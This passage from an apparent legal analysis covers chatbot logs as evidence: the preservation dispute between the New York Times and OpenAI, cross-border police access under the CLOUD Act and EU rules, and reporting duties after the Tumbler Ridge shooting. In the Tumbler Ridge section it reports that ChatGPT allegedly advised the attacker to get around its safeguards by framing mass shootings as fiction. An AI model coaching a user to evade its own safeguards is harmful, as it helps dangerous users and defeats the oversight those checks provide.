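The order conflicted with the GDPR only if the GDPR did not allow OpenAI to keep the data the order covered. Campbell argues on the American University Business Law Review's website that the two were incompatible, because Europeans have a right to erasure and OpenAI could not plausibly claim to have collected their chats in anticipation of a lawsuit.

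This argument leaves out Article 17(3)(e), the exception for data needed for legal claims, which can also cover American lawsuits. OpenAI was defending such a lawsuit and could have faced penalties for destroying evidence. It would still have needed a legal basis for storing the data, probably its legitimate interests.

The harder problem is necessity, because OpenAI did not need to keep every European's deleted chats to answer Judge Wang's question. The news organisations estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were likely to be relevant to their requests. If deleted chats resembled the rest, a random sample of 20 million of them would contain roughly 200 to 1,200 relevant ones. The sampling error on a count of *n* is about 1/√*n*, or between 3% and 7% here. If relevant conversations were a quarter more common among deleted chats than among the others, comparing a sample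 of this size from each group would probably reveal the difference.

In May 2025, however, the parties had not agreed on a sample, and the newspapers might also have wanted individual examples of copying. Article 17(3)(e) therefore probably covered a short freeze on deletion while they negotiated. It is much less clear that the article covered keeping every deleted European chat for more than four months. No European court or regulator appears to have ruled on this.

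OpenAI avoided taking a position on whether the order violated the GDPR. In reply to that question, Lightcap wrote that the company had to follow the law and that the demand "does not align with our privacy standards". Acknowledging a violation could have helped a European regulator build a case against OpenAI, but the company would have weakened its appeal in New York by denying one.

### The agreement of October 2025

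The news organisations and OpenAI negotiated an end to the conflict, which Judge Wang approved on 9 October 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to preserve chats deleted from 26 September onwards. It still had to keep the material it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

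As an exception, OpenAI agreed to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 internet domains, wherever the requests came from. The news organisations had listed these domains, many of which appear to be news sites. The list includes Spanish and British domains, so OpenAI still had to preserve new logs from some European users.

| User | Deleted chats OpenAI had already set aside | Chats deleted later |
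|---|---|---|
| Consumer in Munich | OpenAI may delete them | Normal deletion, usually within 30 days |
| Consumer in Toronto or Texas | OpenAI must keep them | Normal deletion, usually within 30 days |
| Account linked to a listed domain | OpenAI must keep them, at least for requests from outside the carve-out | OpenAI must keep them, even for requests from Europe |
| ChatGPT Enterprise customer | The order did not apply | The order did not apply |

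If the Munich user deleted a chat on 1 June, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July, but the order required the company to keep it until the October agreement, more than three months longer. The agreement set no end date for keeping a chat that a user in Toronto deleted on the same day. OpenAI said in an update on 22 October that it was still storing limited user data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted then were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived on 13 May.

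The carve-out depends on where a request came from, not on the user's nationality, so it does not protect a German who used ChatGPT on a trip to Chicago. Users elsewhere regained the ability to delete new chats, but not control over old ones. Many of them also had a legal right to deletion. EFF counted 19 US states with such laws, as well as many countries outside Europe.

Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies on litigation, describe the European exclusion as a privacy compliance measure and take the agreement as a sign that courts will narrow preservation orders when companies document the problems. Their advice is useful, but the order contains no finding that the GDPR prevails over American discovery and no explanation for the exclusion. Judge Wang approved a compromise that both sides had requested. Another company can cite it as a workable model, but a plaintiff who refuses the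 same terms can fairly reply that no court has required them.

The news organisations may have lost little by making this concession. US copyright law generally does not cover copying that takes place entirely abroad, so European chats were probably less useful to them than American ones. They also kept the old logs from everywhere else. A plaintiff whose main evidence was in Europe would have less reason to make the same concession.

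The agreement also did not free OpenAI from the ordinary duty to keep evidence. It expressly left in place Rule 37(e) of the US civil procedure rules, which lets courts penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit.

### The 20 million conversations

The parties were meanwhile disputing a different set of logs. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), these were consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 that OpenAI had kept in its ordinary storage. The news organisations wanted to read them, so this dispute concerned disclosure as well as retention.

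OpenAI compresses old conversations, and it told the court that it would have to decompress all of them to search their text. The parties therefore looked for a sample. In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, and in July they asked the court for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, from which the company would remove names and other private details.

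They had not settled what would happen to the sample. In October OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only those conversations related to the plaintiffs' articles. The news organisations asked for all 20 million conversations and accused the company of going back on a deal. OpenAI replied that it had never agreed to produce the whole sample.

In early November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the full de-identified sample. She found that conversations that did not reproduce any articles could still matter, because OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that depends partly on whether the use harms the market for the originals. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order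 that restricts how the parties may use the data.

In a filing to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It cited a 2021 ruling on chat logs from the weight-loss company Noom, in which another judge of the same court had ordered the parties to use search terms first. It also argued that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

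OpenAI's alternative would have exposed far fewer people, but the company would have controlled the search. If its search terms missed paraphrased articles, the news organisations might never have found out. They would also have struggled to check how common copying was without access to the conversations that contained none. A neutral expert could have partly addressed this problem by running the searches and testing them on a small random subset.

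On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld the order. He reviewed Judge Wang's decision only for clear errors and held that the law did not require her to choose the least intrusive method. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court refused to give a regulator thousands of irrelevant wiretapped conversations. Judge Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the people wiretapped in that case, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material.

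The October carve-out does not seem to have kept Europeans out of the sample. OpenAI's public description of the sample mentions no exclusion for them, and its objection referred to the privacy of "millions of users worldwide". A conversation the Munich user had in 2023 could therefore be among the 20 million. If the de-identification made it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it. But OpenAI had told the court that people might still be traceable. If so, some of the sample remained personal data, and the company would also need a justification under European law for disclosing it. The GDPR's rules on transfers abroad have their own exception for legal claims, again limited to what is necessary.

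OpenAI's retention practices had made the sample possible. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. This criticism is a little unfair because many users want to return to old chats, but shorter retention would have left OpenAI with less to hand over.

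On 9 July 2026, after the handover, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the plaintiffs had selected for the sample, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were "unusable". OpenAI made about 19 billion automatic redactions, according to *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. That would be an average of 950 per conversation.

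The plaintiffs also say OpenAI had two other de-identified collections, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, before the lawsuit began. They accuse it of concealing these for almost two years while telling the court that such searches were extremely difficult. OpenAI calls the allegations false and says the publishers are trying to access irrelevant user conversations.

O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the news organisations consider the misconduct serious enough to distort the evidence. The organisations want OpenAI to pay legal fees, and they want the court to accept that the deleted logs could have contained large amounts of their journalism. If the court accepts this, records that nobody can now examine would put OpenAI at a disadvantage at trial. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. As of 2 November,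 it had also yet to decide whether either side should win without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

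## Police demands for records held in another country

Police who want AI logs from a provider in another country have traditionally used mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. This is slow, so the United States, the EU and Brazil now allow their authorities to order some companies to hand over records directly, even if the records are abroad. These orders can require a company to disclose records that another country's law forbids it to disclose.

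### How mutual legal assistance works

Suppose police in Canada learn that the fraudster who cheated the Canadian victim wrote the messages with a US company's chatbot. A Canadian judge can sign an order for the conversations, but Canadian officers can't enforce it in California. Under the treaty between the two countries, the request instead goes through five steps:

1. The police and a prosecutor write a request that describes the suspected offence and explains why they need the records.
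2. Canada's justice department checks the request and sends it to the US Department of Justice.
3. Officials there compare it with the treaty and US law, and may return it with questions.
4. A US prosecutor applies to a federal judge for a warrant. To get the text of the conversations, the prosecutor must show probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely that the text contains evidence of a crime.
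5. The provider gives the records to US officials, who review them and send them to Canada.

The fourth step causes many delays because police in other countries often work to a different standard and have to rewrite their requests. A 2013 US report estimated that requests took about 10 months on average, according to *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a CSIS paper by two people who had worked on surveillance policy at Google and Meta. Many countries gave up making requests.

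The system worked tolerably when most evidence was in the country where the crime took place, but then people around the world began using American email and social media. *Unpacking the CLOUD Act* cites a European Commission finding that investigators sought data from providers abroad in over 55% of EU investigations. In many of the requests the United States receives, the provider is the investigation's only connection to the country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources*.

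An average request for records held in another country takes ten months to succeed, so a chatbot log that the provider deletes after 30 days would normally be gone long before then. US law lets a US agency tell a provider to preserve records for 90 days and renew that preservation request for another 90. This protects the log for only about six months, so unless the provider agrees to keep it longer, it could still be deleted some four months before an average request succeeds.

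Providers could not volunteer the records because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids the companies it covers to disclose the contents of users' communications unless an exception applies. The Act had no exception for ordinary orders from foreign courts, so it could stop a US email company from obeying a British order even if the suspect, the victim and the crime were all in Britain. CSIS also describes a benefit of this restriction. If Iran demanded a dissident's emails from Microsoft, the company could truthfully reply that US law prohibited it from handing them over.

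### Microsoft Ireland and the reach of US warrants

US investigators had the opposite problem when American companies stored data abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account records it held in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that the government should ask Ireland for help. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

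A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016, holding that warrants under the Stored Communications Act did not reach data stored only abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but on 23 March Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a spending bill. On 17 April the Court set aside the earlier judgment without deciding the question, because the new law had made the dispute moot (Daskal 2018, *Microsoft Ireland, the CLOUD Act, and International Lawmaking 2.0*).

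Under Microsoft's position, police access to records would have depended on how a company arranged its servers. Google's systems moved files between countries automatically, so an email could leave Ireland before a judge ruled on the warrant application. But the US government's position gave Ireland no say over records stored on its territory, and other states could use the same argument to demand Americans' data.

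The first part of the CLOUD Act adopts the government's position by requiring providers covered by the Stored Communications Act to preserve or produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Canadian critics such as BSIA (2026), a school of international affairs, object that this exposes even their government's data, including defence communications, to American demands without review by a Canadian judge or notice to Ottawa. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French government data, although he said it had not happened.

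In *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, Daskal (2026) replies that the Act created no new surveillance power, because investigators must meet the same standard and follow the same process as before. That is correct, but the Canadian complaint is about which country's judge applies the standard. Several governments have responded with rules that favor cloud companies outside American control. In November 2026 the US secretary of state told diplomats to challenge such rules, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026).

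### Agreements that lift the American ban

The second part of the CLOUD Act lets the US government sign executive agreements with countries that meet standards on human rights and the rule of law. US companies may then answer those countries' orders directly, without a US judge reviewing each one. The orders must concern serious crime and must not infringe freedom of speech or target Americans or anyone in the United States. In return, the partner country must lift its own bans on disclosing data to US authorities.

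An agreement removes the American ban but doesn't oblige the company to comply. If a British court orders a US provider to produce a conversation, any duty to obey comes from British law. The US and UK governments each have an office that handles orders under their agreement. The American office checks and certifies US orders and sends them directly to British companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Landmark US-UK Data Access Agreement Enters Force* (2022).

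That agreement took effect in October 2022. Salgado (2025), in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement*, analysed the Justice Department's first report on how the agreement has been used. By October 2024 Britain had sent 20,142 requests to US providers, and the United States had sent 63 to British ones. Britain reported that in the first half of 2024 the agreement had contributed to 368 arrests and helped identify 41 threats to life.

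These numbers are weak evidence about access to stored logs. Only 37 of the British requests were overseas production orders for stored data, which would normally cover a saved chatbot conversation. The rest used the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly to wiretap people, which mutual legal assistance does not allow. Britain also kept sending requests through the old treaty at the same rate. Salgado suggests requiring the parties to try the agreement first, unless that would clearly be futile.

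Some British companies still hesitated to answer US requests under the agreement because they feared liability under British data protection law. The British government also demanded access to encrypted Apple backups and, according to Daskal, used the agreement to support this demand, even though the CLOUD Act bars agreements from creating duties to decrypt. By March 2026, Australia was the only other country with an agreement, and talks with Canada and the EU had stalled.

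The CLOUD Act also introduced a procedure for providers facing a conflict between US and foreign law. A provider that receives a US demand for a communication's contents has 14 days to file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel or change the demand. The customer must be neither an American nor a US resident, and disclosure must create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government needs an executive agreement with the United States and must give providers similar rights to object. The judge can grant the motion only if disclosure would actually break that law and the interests of justice favor the provider.

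Only Britain and Australia have agreements, so the motion is unavailable where a conflict is most likely. If a US warrant demands the Munich user's conversation and the provider believes that German or EU law forbids disclosure, the provider cannot file the motion. The CLOUD Act leaves the provider free to ask the court for comity, but the court would then apply the same uncertain balancing that US courts use in civil cases.

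### Europe's ban and Europe's own orders

Article 48 of the GDPR is the EU law most likely to create such a conflict. It makes a foreign court judgment or agency decision that demands personal data enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A US warrant sent straight to a provider is not based on one. But the rule applies "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer", so it isn't an absolute ban on handing over the data.

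The European Data Protection Board's guidelines require both a legal basis for disclosing the data and one of the GDPR's grounds for sending it abroad. Suppose the Dublin subsidiary holds the Munich log and its US parent receives the warrant. The parent may have enough control over the log to fall under the CLOUD Act, but the subsidiary still needs the legal basis and the transfer ground before it sends the log to California.

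In 2019 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor examined US warrants under the CLOUD Act and saw little room to comply lawfully without an international agreement, except to protect someone's vital interests. Obeying a warrant to find a kidnapped child might therefore be lawful, but obeying one in an ordinary fraud case probably would not be. The European Commission had told the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that the public interest in fighting serious crime could sometimes justify a transfer, which suggests a somewhat wider exception.

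Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed an authority in one member state to order a provider's office or legal representative in another to produce or preserve records, without first asking the second state's government to collect them. According to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026), the provider normally has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to life, and a preservation order lasts 60 days, with a possible extension of 30. Penalties can reach 2% of worldwide turnover.

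A judge must approve any order for the content of communications, and the suspected crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, apart from some listed offences. In some cases the state where the provider has its office is also notified and can refuse the order, for instance because it manifestly breaches fundamental rights. The provider usually sees only a standard certificate that omits the reasoning behind the order, so it may struggle to recognise a weak case.

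Whether the Regulation covers chatbots is uncertain. It covers services that store or process data for users only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. ChatGPT's saved history probably meets that condition, but a business connection that stores nothing probably does not. The Regulation was also slow to take practical effect, according to Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026), with significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other member states when it became applicable.

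A provider that believes a production order would break the law of a country outside the EU can submit a reasoned objection. If the authority that issued the order wants to maintain it, a court in that authority's state must review the objection. The court first decides whether the foreign law applies and forbids disclosure. If so, it weighs the interests behind that law, the case's connections to each country, the seriousness of the crime and the penalties the provider could face.

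| | US motion to quash | EU review of a production order |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign laws that count | Those of states with an executive agreement, currently Britain and Australia | Those of any country outside the EU |
| Deadline for the provider | 14 days | 10 days |
| Users covered | Only people who are neither Americans nor US residents | Anyone |
| While the court decides | The provider preserves the data but usually need not produce it | The order is suspended |
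| If there is a true conflict | The court weighs both states' interests and may still enforce the demand | The court weighs both states' interests and may still enforce the order |

The European procedure takes much more account of foreign law, but the provider may still be unable to obey both states. If a German court decides that a murder investigation in Munich outweighs the US Stored Communications Act, the provider must choose which law to break. An agreement between the EU and the United States could prevent this by lifting the Act's ban on disclosure for European orders.

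### Two treaties on cybercrime

A treaty with many members could in principle replace dozens of bilateral agreements. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires members to help each other obtain electronic evidence. Its second additional protocol, opened for signature in 2022, would let police ask a provider in another member state directly for subscriber information, such as the name and contact details behind an account. For traffic data, which shows when and with what an account communicated, one government would send an order to the other, and the receiving government would make the provider comply.

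The protocol doesn't let police order a foreign provider to hand over content. The Canadian investigators could use it to learn who held the fraudster's account, but they would still need mutual legal assistance to get the prompts. The protocol speeds up that assistance in emergencies. It takes effect only after five states have ratified it. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023.

Digital rights groups object that disclosing even a name can endanger someone, such as an anonymous critic of a government, and that the provider's home state might never examine the request. The protocol's defenders reply that a member can insist on being notified, require a prosecutor or judge to issue the request, or opt out of direct requests. Each government has to choose to use these safeguards, and one that wants fast access to foreign data may be reluctant to slow down other states' requests for data held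 in its territory.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could have a much wider membership. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It relies mainly on governments asking each other for help. It covers electronic evidence of any serious crime, not only cybercrime, and defines a serious crime as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

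Human Rights Watch and others have criticised this definition because some countries impose such sentences for criticising the government or for same-sex relationships. An official in one of these countries could use the Convention to request a user's chatbot conversations about either subject. Supporters point out that, under the Convention, states may not interpret it as permission to suppress human rights. A state may also refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their religion or political opinions.

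I would expect those refusals to work well.

A German or American official is likely to refuse a request for records to help punish a dissident. But the Convention doesn't require refusal, it only allows it, so it offers little protection if the provider is in a country whose government would punish the same user.

### Arrests and direct orders in Brazil

Some governments have pressured whatever part of a foreign company they could reach. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because Facebook's subsidiary WhatsApp had not handed over messages in a drug case. The court had already imposed fines that rose to 1 million reais a day. An appeals judge freed Dzodan the next day. Between December 2015 and July 2016, Brazilian judges also ordered WhatsApp blocked nationwide three times, and higher courts lifted each block within about a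 day.

None of this could produce the messages. WhatsApp said it did not store them after delivery, and in April 2016 it finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading them. Most chatbot providers store conversations in a form they can read, so threats against their local staff would be more likely to work, unless the provider had deleted the log or the customer held the only key.

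An association of technology companies asked Brazil's Supreme Court to confirm the validity of the country's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, which the companies regarded as the proper route to data held there. In February 2023 the court upheld the treaty but ruled that Brazilian authorities may also order providers that serve Brazil to produce data directly, under the Marco Civil and the Budapest Convention.

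The ruling settled what Brazilian law permits, but it could not lift the American ban on disclosure. A provider covered by the Stored Communications Act can still receive a Brazilian order for the text of a conversation that it cannot obey without breaking American law. A CSIS paper proposes a limited executive agreement with Brazil, perhaps restricted to certain crimes or agencies. It warns that countries shut out of such agreements are more likely to turn to fines, arrests and local storage rules.

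### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from a prompt, whereas most police demands start with a known account. It was the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. Agents were investigating the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges. One prompt was "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?", according to Cybersecurity News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*.

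Abdalla considers this request appropriately narrow, and it did seek only one person. A less distinctive prompt could match many people. Suppose a provider stores 20 billion conversations, and one in 100 million contains the phrase the police are looking for. The search would return about 200 conversations, nearly all of which could belong to innocent people. Limiting the request to accounts used to enter two known prompts, or to a precise time, would shorten the list considerably.

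OpenAI's policy requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which a prompt alone may not do. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) urges AI companies to resist broad searches early. She cites as a precedent geofence warrants, which demand data on every phone near a given place at a given time. After Google began complying, these grew to over a quarter of the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

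Foreign police would find this technique harder to use through an executive agreement. Orders under the US–UK agreement must target a specific person, account, device or other identifier and cannot be used to collect data in bulk, according to Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019). Britain might argue that a sufficiently unusual prompt is an identifier. But the agreement also bars Britain from targeting Americans, and police who don't know who typed a prompt can't easily rule out that an American did.

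### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The Act protects communications held by two types of service. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. Congress wrote these definitions in 1986, and neither mentions software that answers questions.

Pfefferkorn thinks the Act clearly covers prompts and outputs. Courts have long treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though no person is at the other end. The Homeland Security warrant also cited the Act, though she concedes the agent may have copied the wording from a template. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably count as both types of service.

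The best counterargument is that the Act may not protect conversations the company can use to train new models. For remote computing services, the Act protects contents that the company holds solely to provide storage or processing, and the protection can lapse if the company may access them for other purposes. A court might then protect users who had opted out of training but not those who hadn't. In December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

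If higher courts decide that the Act does not apply, the American ban on giving conversations to foreign police will end. A German court reviewing an objection under the e-Evidence Regulation would find no conflict with the Act and could enforce the order. Brazil would no longer need an agreement. Other privacy laws would still limit disclosure, as would the provider's own policy, which it can change.

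The executive agreements would also lose much of their purpose. Britain accepted limits on its orders, including the ban on targeting Americans, because US companies could not otherwise answer them. Those limits apply only to orders made under the agreement, so if no American law stops OpenAI from answering an ordinary British order, Britain could avoid the limits by sending one.

US investigators would face uncertainty too, because the CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad applies only to the two types of service defined in the 1986 Act. A provider outside both could revive Microsoft's argument about its Dublin server. Prosecutors would have to rely on older cases that let courts demand foreign records from companies within their jurisdiction. Pervaiz (2026) notes in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the 1986 Act's definitions of these services also shape the Budapest and UN conventions.

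Congress could remove the doubt by naming AI prompts and outputs in the Stored Communications Act. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes replacing the Act's various standards for content with a single warrant requirement. If that requirement expressly covered chatbots, foreign governments would again need mutual legal assistance or an executive agreement to get conversations from a US provider.

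## Duties to report dangerous users to the police

Police can demand a chatbot log only if they know that it might matter. An AI company may learn of a danger months before the police do, because its safety systems check users' conversations. Countries differ on whether the company must then tell the police, or is even allowed to. These questions became urgent after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

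### What OpenAI knew before the attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. According to a complaint reported by Michigan Public (2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but told no one outside the company.

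The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that several OpenAI employees urged senior leaders to alert Canadian police because they thought the shooter's conversations showed a real intent to commit violence. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the review team formally recommended a referral to police and that management refused. No court has tested that allegation.

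Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after the police published her name.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the minister for AI, committing OpenAI to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use. She also wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals and would refer the account banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

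Work on the new criteria had begun "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack. If OpenAI had applied them to accounts it had already banned, it might have referred this account to the police in time. A company can recheck banned accounts against new criteria only if it still has the flagged conversations, which is an argument for keeping them longer than ordinary chats.

### Where to set the threshold

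In June 2025 OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk" of violence. A risk is credible if there is good reason to think the person intends violence and could carry it out, and imminent if the violence is likely to happen soon. The attack came about eight months after the ban. The reviewers may therefore have applied the rule correctly and still missed a future killer, because the rule suits a bomb threat better than an attack prepared over many months.

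The revised criteria allow the company to report users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. This is sensible because police can check a name against firearms records and earlier calls to the same address, while the company sees little beyond the conversation. Banning the account does not remove the danger and may leave the company knowing less about the user, as it did here. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) lists other attackers who allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare, including a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and a teenager who stabbed people at a school in Finland.

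These cases show that some attackers confide in chatbots, but not how many harmless people write similar things. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning attacks. A strict threshold flags 20 of them and 500 harmless users, so one referral in 26 is correct. A looser threshold flags 40 of them and 20,000 harmless users, so only about one referral in 500 is correct. The looser threshold flags 20 more attackers but also 19,500 more harmless users, or 975 for each additional attacker.

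I invented those numbers, but any realistic ones would have the same problem, because attackers are so rare.

A false alarm can bring armed officers to the home of a novelist or a frightened teenager. It can also discourage people with violent thoughts from discussing them with a service that might have steered them towards help. Some would switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company could see their conversations. But reviewers can't ignore everything that looks like fiction. ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press.

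The right threshold also depends on what the police do with a referral. If they send it to specialists who start with a few discreet checks, a company can reasonably refer more people. The company could also send only a name and a short explanation. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) explains that Canadian police with reasonable grounds to suspect an offence can, without a judge's approval, demand that a company preserve data, but they normally need a judge's order to obtain the conversations. A brief tip would therefore let a judge decide whether the police should read the rest, though it could be difficult to enforce either the demand or the order against a company in California.

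A single global threshold for reporting users would also be dangerous, because the consequences of a report vary by country. A user who writes angrily about killing the president might get a polite visit from the police in one country and a long prison sentence in another. A company that lowers its threshold for Canada should not automatically lower it for police everywhere.

### The dispute over the chat logs

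After the shooting, British Columbia's government asked OpenAI for the attacker's chat history, but the company refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner also asked for information about OpenAI's policies and ChatGPT's interactions with the attacker. When the company did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and ordered it to produce the information in September, according to *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (Noovo Info, 2026). The investigation covers how OpenAI used personal information and whether that use was appropriate, given that ChatGPT's answers might influence behavior.

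OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, according to a 27 October announcement in the *Newsroom* of the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC. The office also took part in the joint Canadian investigation that criticised OpenAI's retention practices in May.

The province had meanwhile sued OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in San Francisco, where victims and their families had already filed dozens of claims. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the families' cases. It argues that the witnesses and much of the evidence about what caused the attack are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to call the police.

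OpenAI's positions are in some tension. In California it recommends British Columbia as a place where courts can compel evidence, while in British Columbia it is resisting a regulator's order to produce evidence. But a company can accept a court's authority and still dispute a regulator's order, and OpenAI's application puts that dispute before a judge there.

OpenAI also asked the Californian court to keep the chat logs in the case secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December because she found that the company had not shown the specific, compelling reasons needed to outweigh the public's usual access to court records. She thought a blanket seal was particularly inappropriate because Mother Jones had already published many of the messages.

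OpenAI's other arguments also failed:

- **The police investigation.** The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had not asked for secrecy.
- **British Columbia's privacy law.** OpenAI had referred to it only vaguely. In more than a month, nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest, and the provincial government itself opposed sealing.
- **The Stored Communications Act.** OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

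The judge therefore never had to decide what British Columbia's privacy law requires, or whether it conflicts with American rules on open courts. A company that relies on foreign law needs to identify the provision that binds it, and its argument will be weak if that country's government opposes it in court. The finding on the Stored Communications Act is also narrow. A trial judge found only that one company had not proved its point in a dispute about secrecy, not that the Act never covers chatbots.

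Judge Corley allowed the plaintiffs' requested redactions of advice on making explosives and other weapons, but not of possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor are a central issue in the case. She ordered the logs, except the conversations about weapons, to be released on 8 December. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, wrote that day that the logs were still due to be unsealed. It is not clear whether the release went ahead.

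### Permission in North America, a duty in Europe

OpenAI did not need a court order to warn the police in June 2025. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider voluntarily disclose the contents of communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy uses similar terms, and treats the Tumbler Ridge case as a sign that governments have too little oversight of how companies make these decisions.

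The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. It also fits OpenAI's old threshold better than its new one. A reviewer who fears that a user might someday attack a school would struggle to call that an emergency requiring disclosure without delay. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the new, looser threshold could therefore lead OpenAI to disclose conversations without a clear legal basis, unless another exception applies, such as the user's consent.

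Read literally, the emergency exception does not allow a provider to send conversations to foreign police such as the RCMP, because the Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body. The provider could give the RCMP the user's name and account details, because the Act's limits on sharing those apply only to American authorities. It could then send the conversations to the FBI, which could pass them on. American companies have long answered emergency requests from foreign police, so they may not read the exception so strictly.

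In the EU, by contrast, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, and to give them all the relevant information it has. The crime may have happened, be happening or be likely to happen, so the danger need not be imminent. The service reports to the member state where the crime, the suspect or the victim is. If it can't tell which state that is, it informs the authorities where it is based, or Europol.

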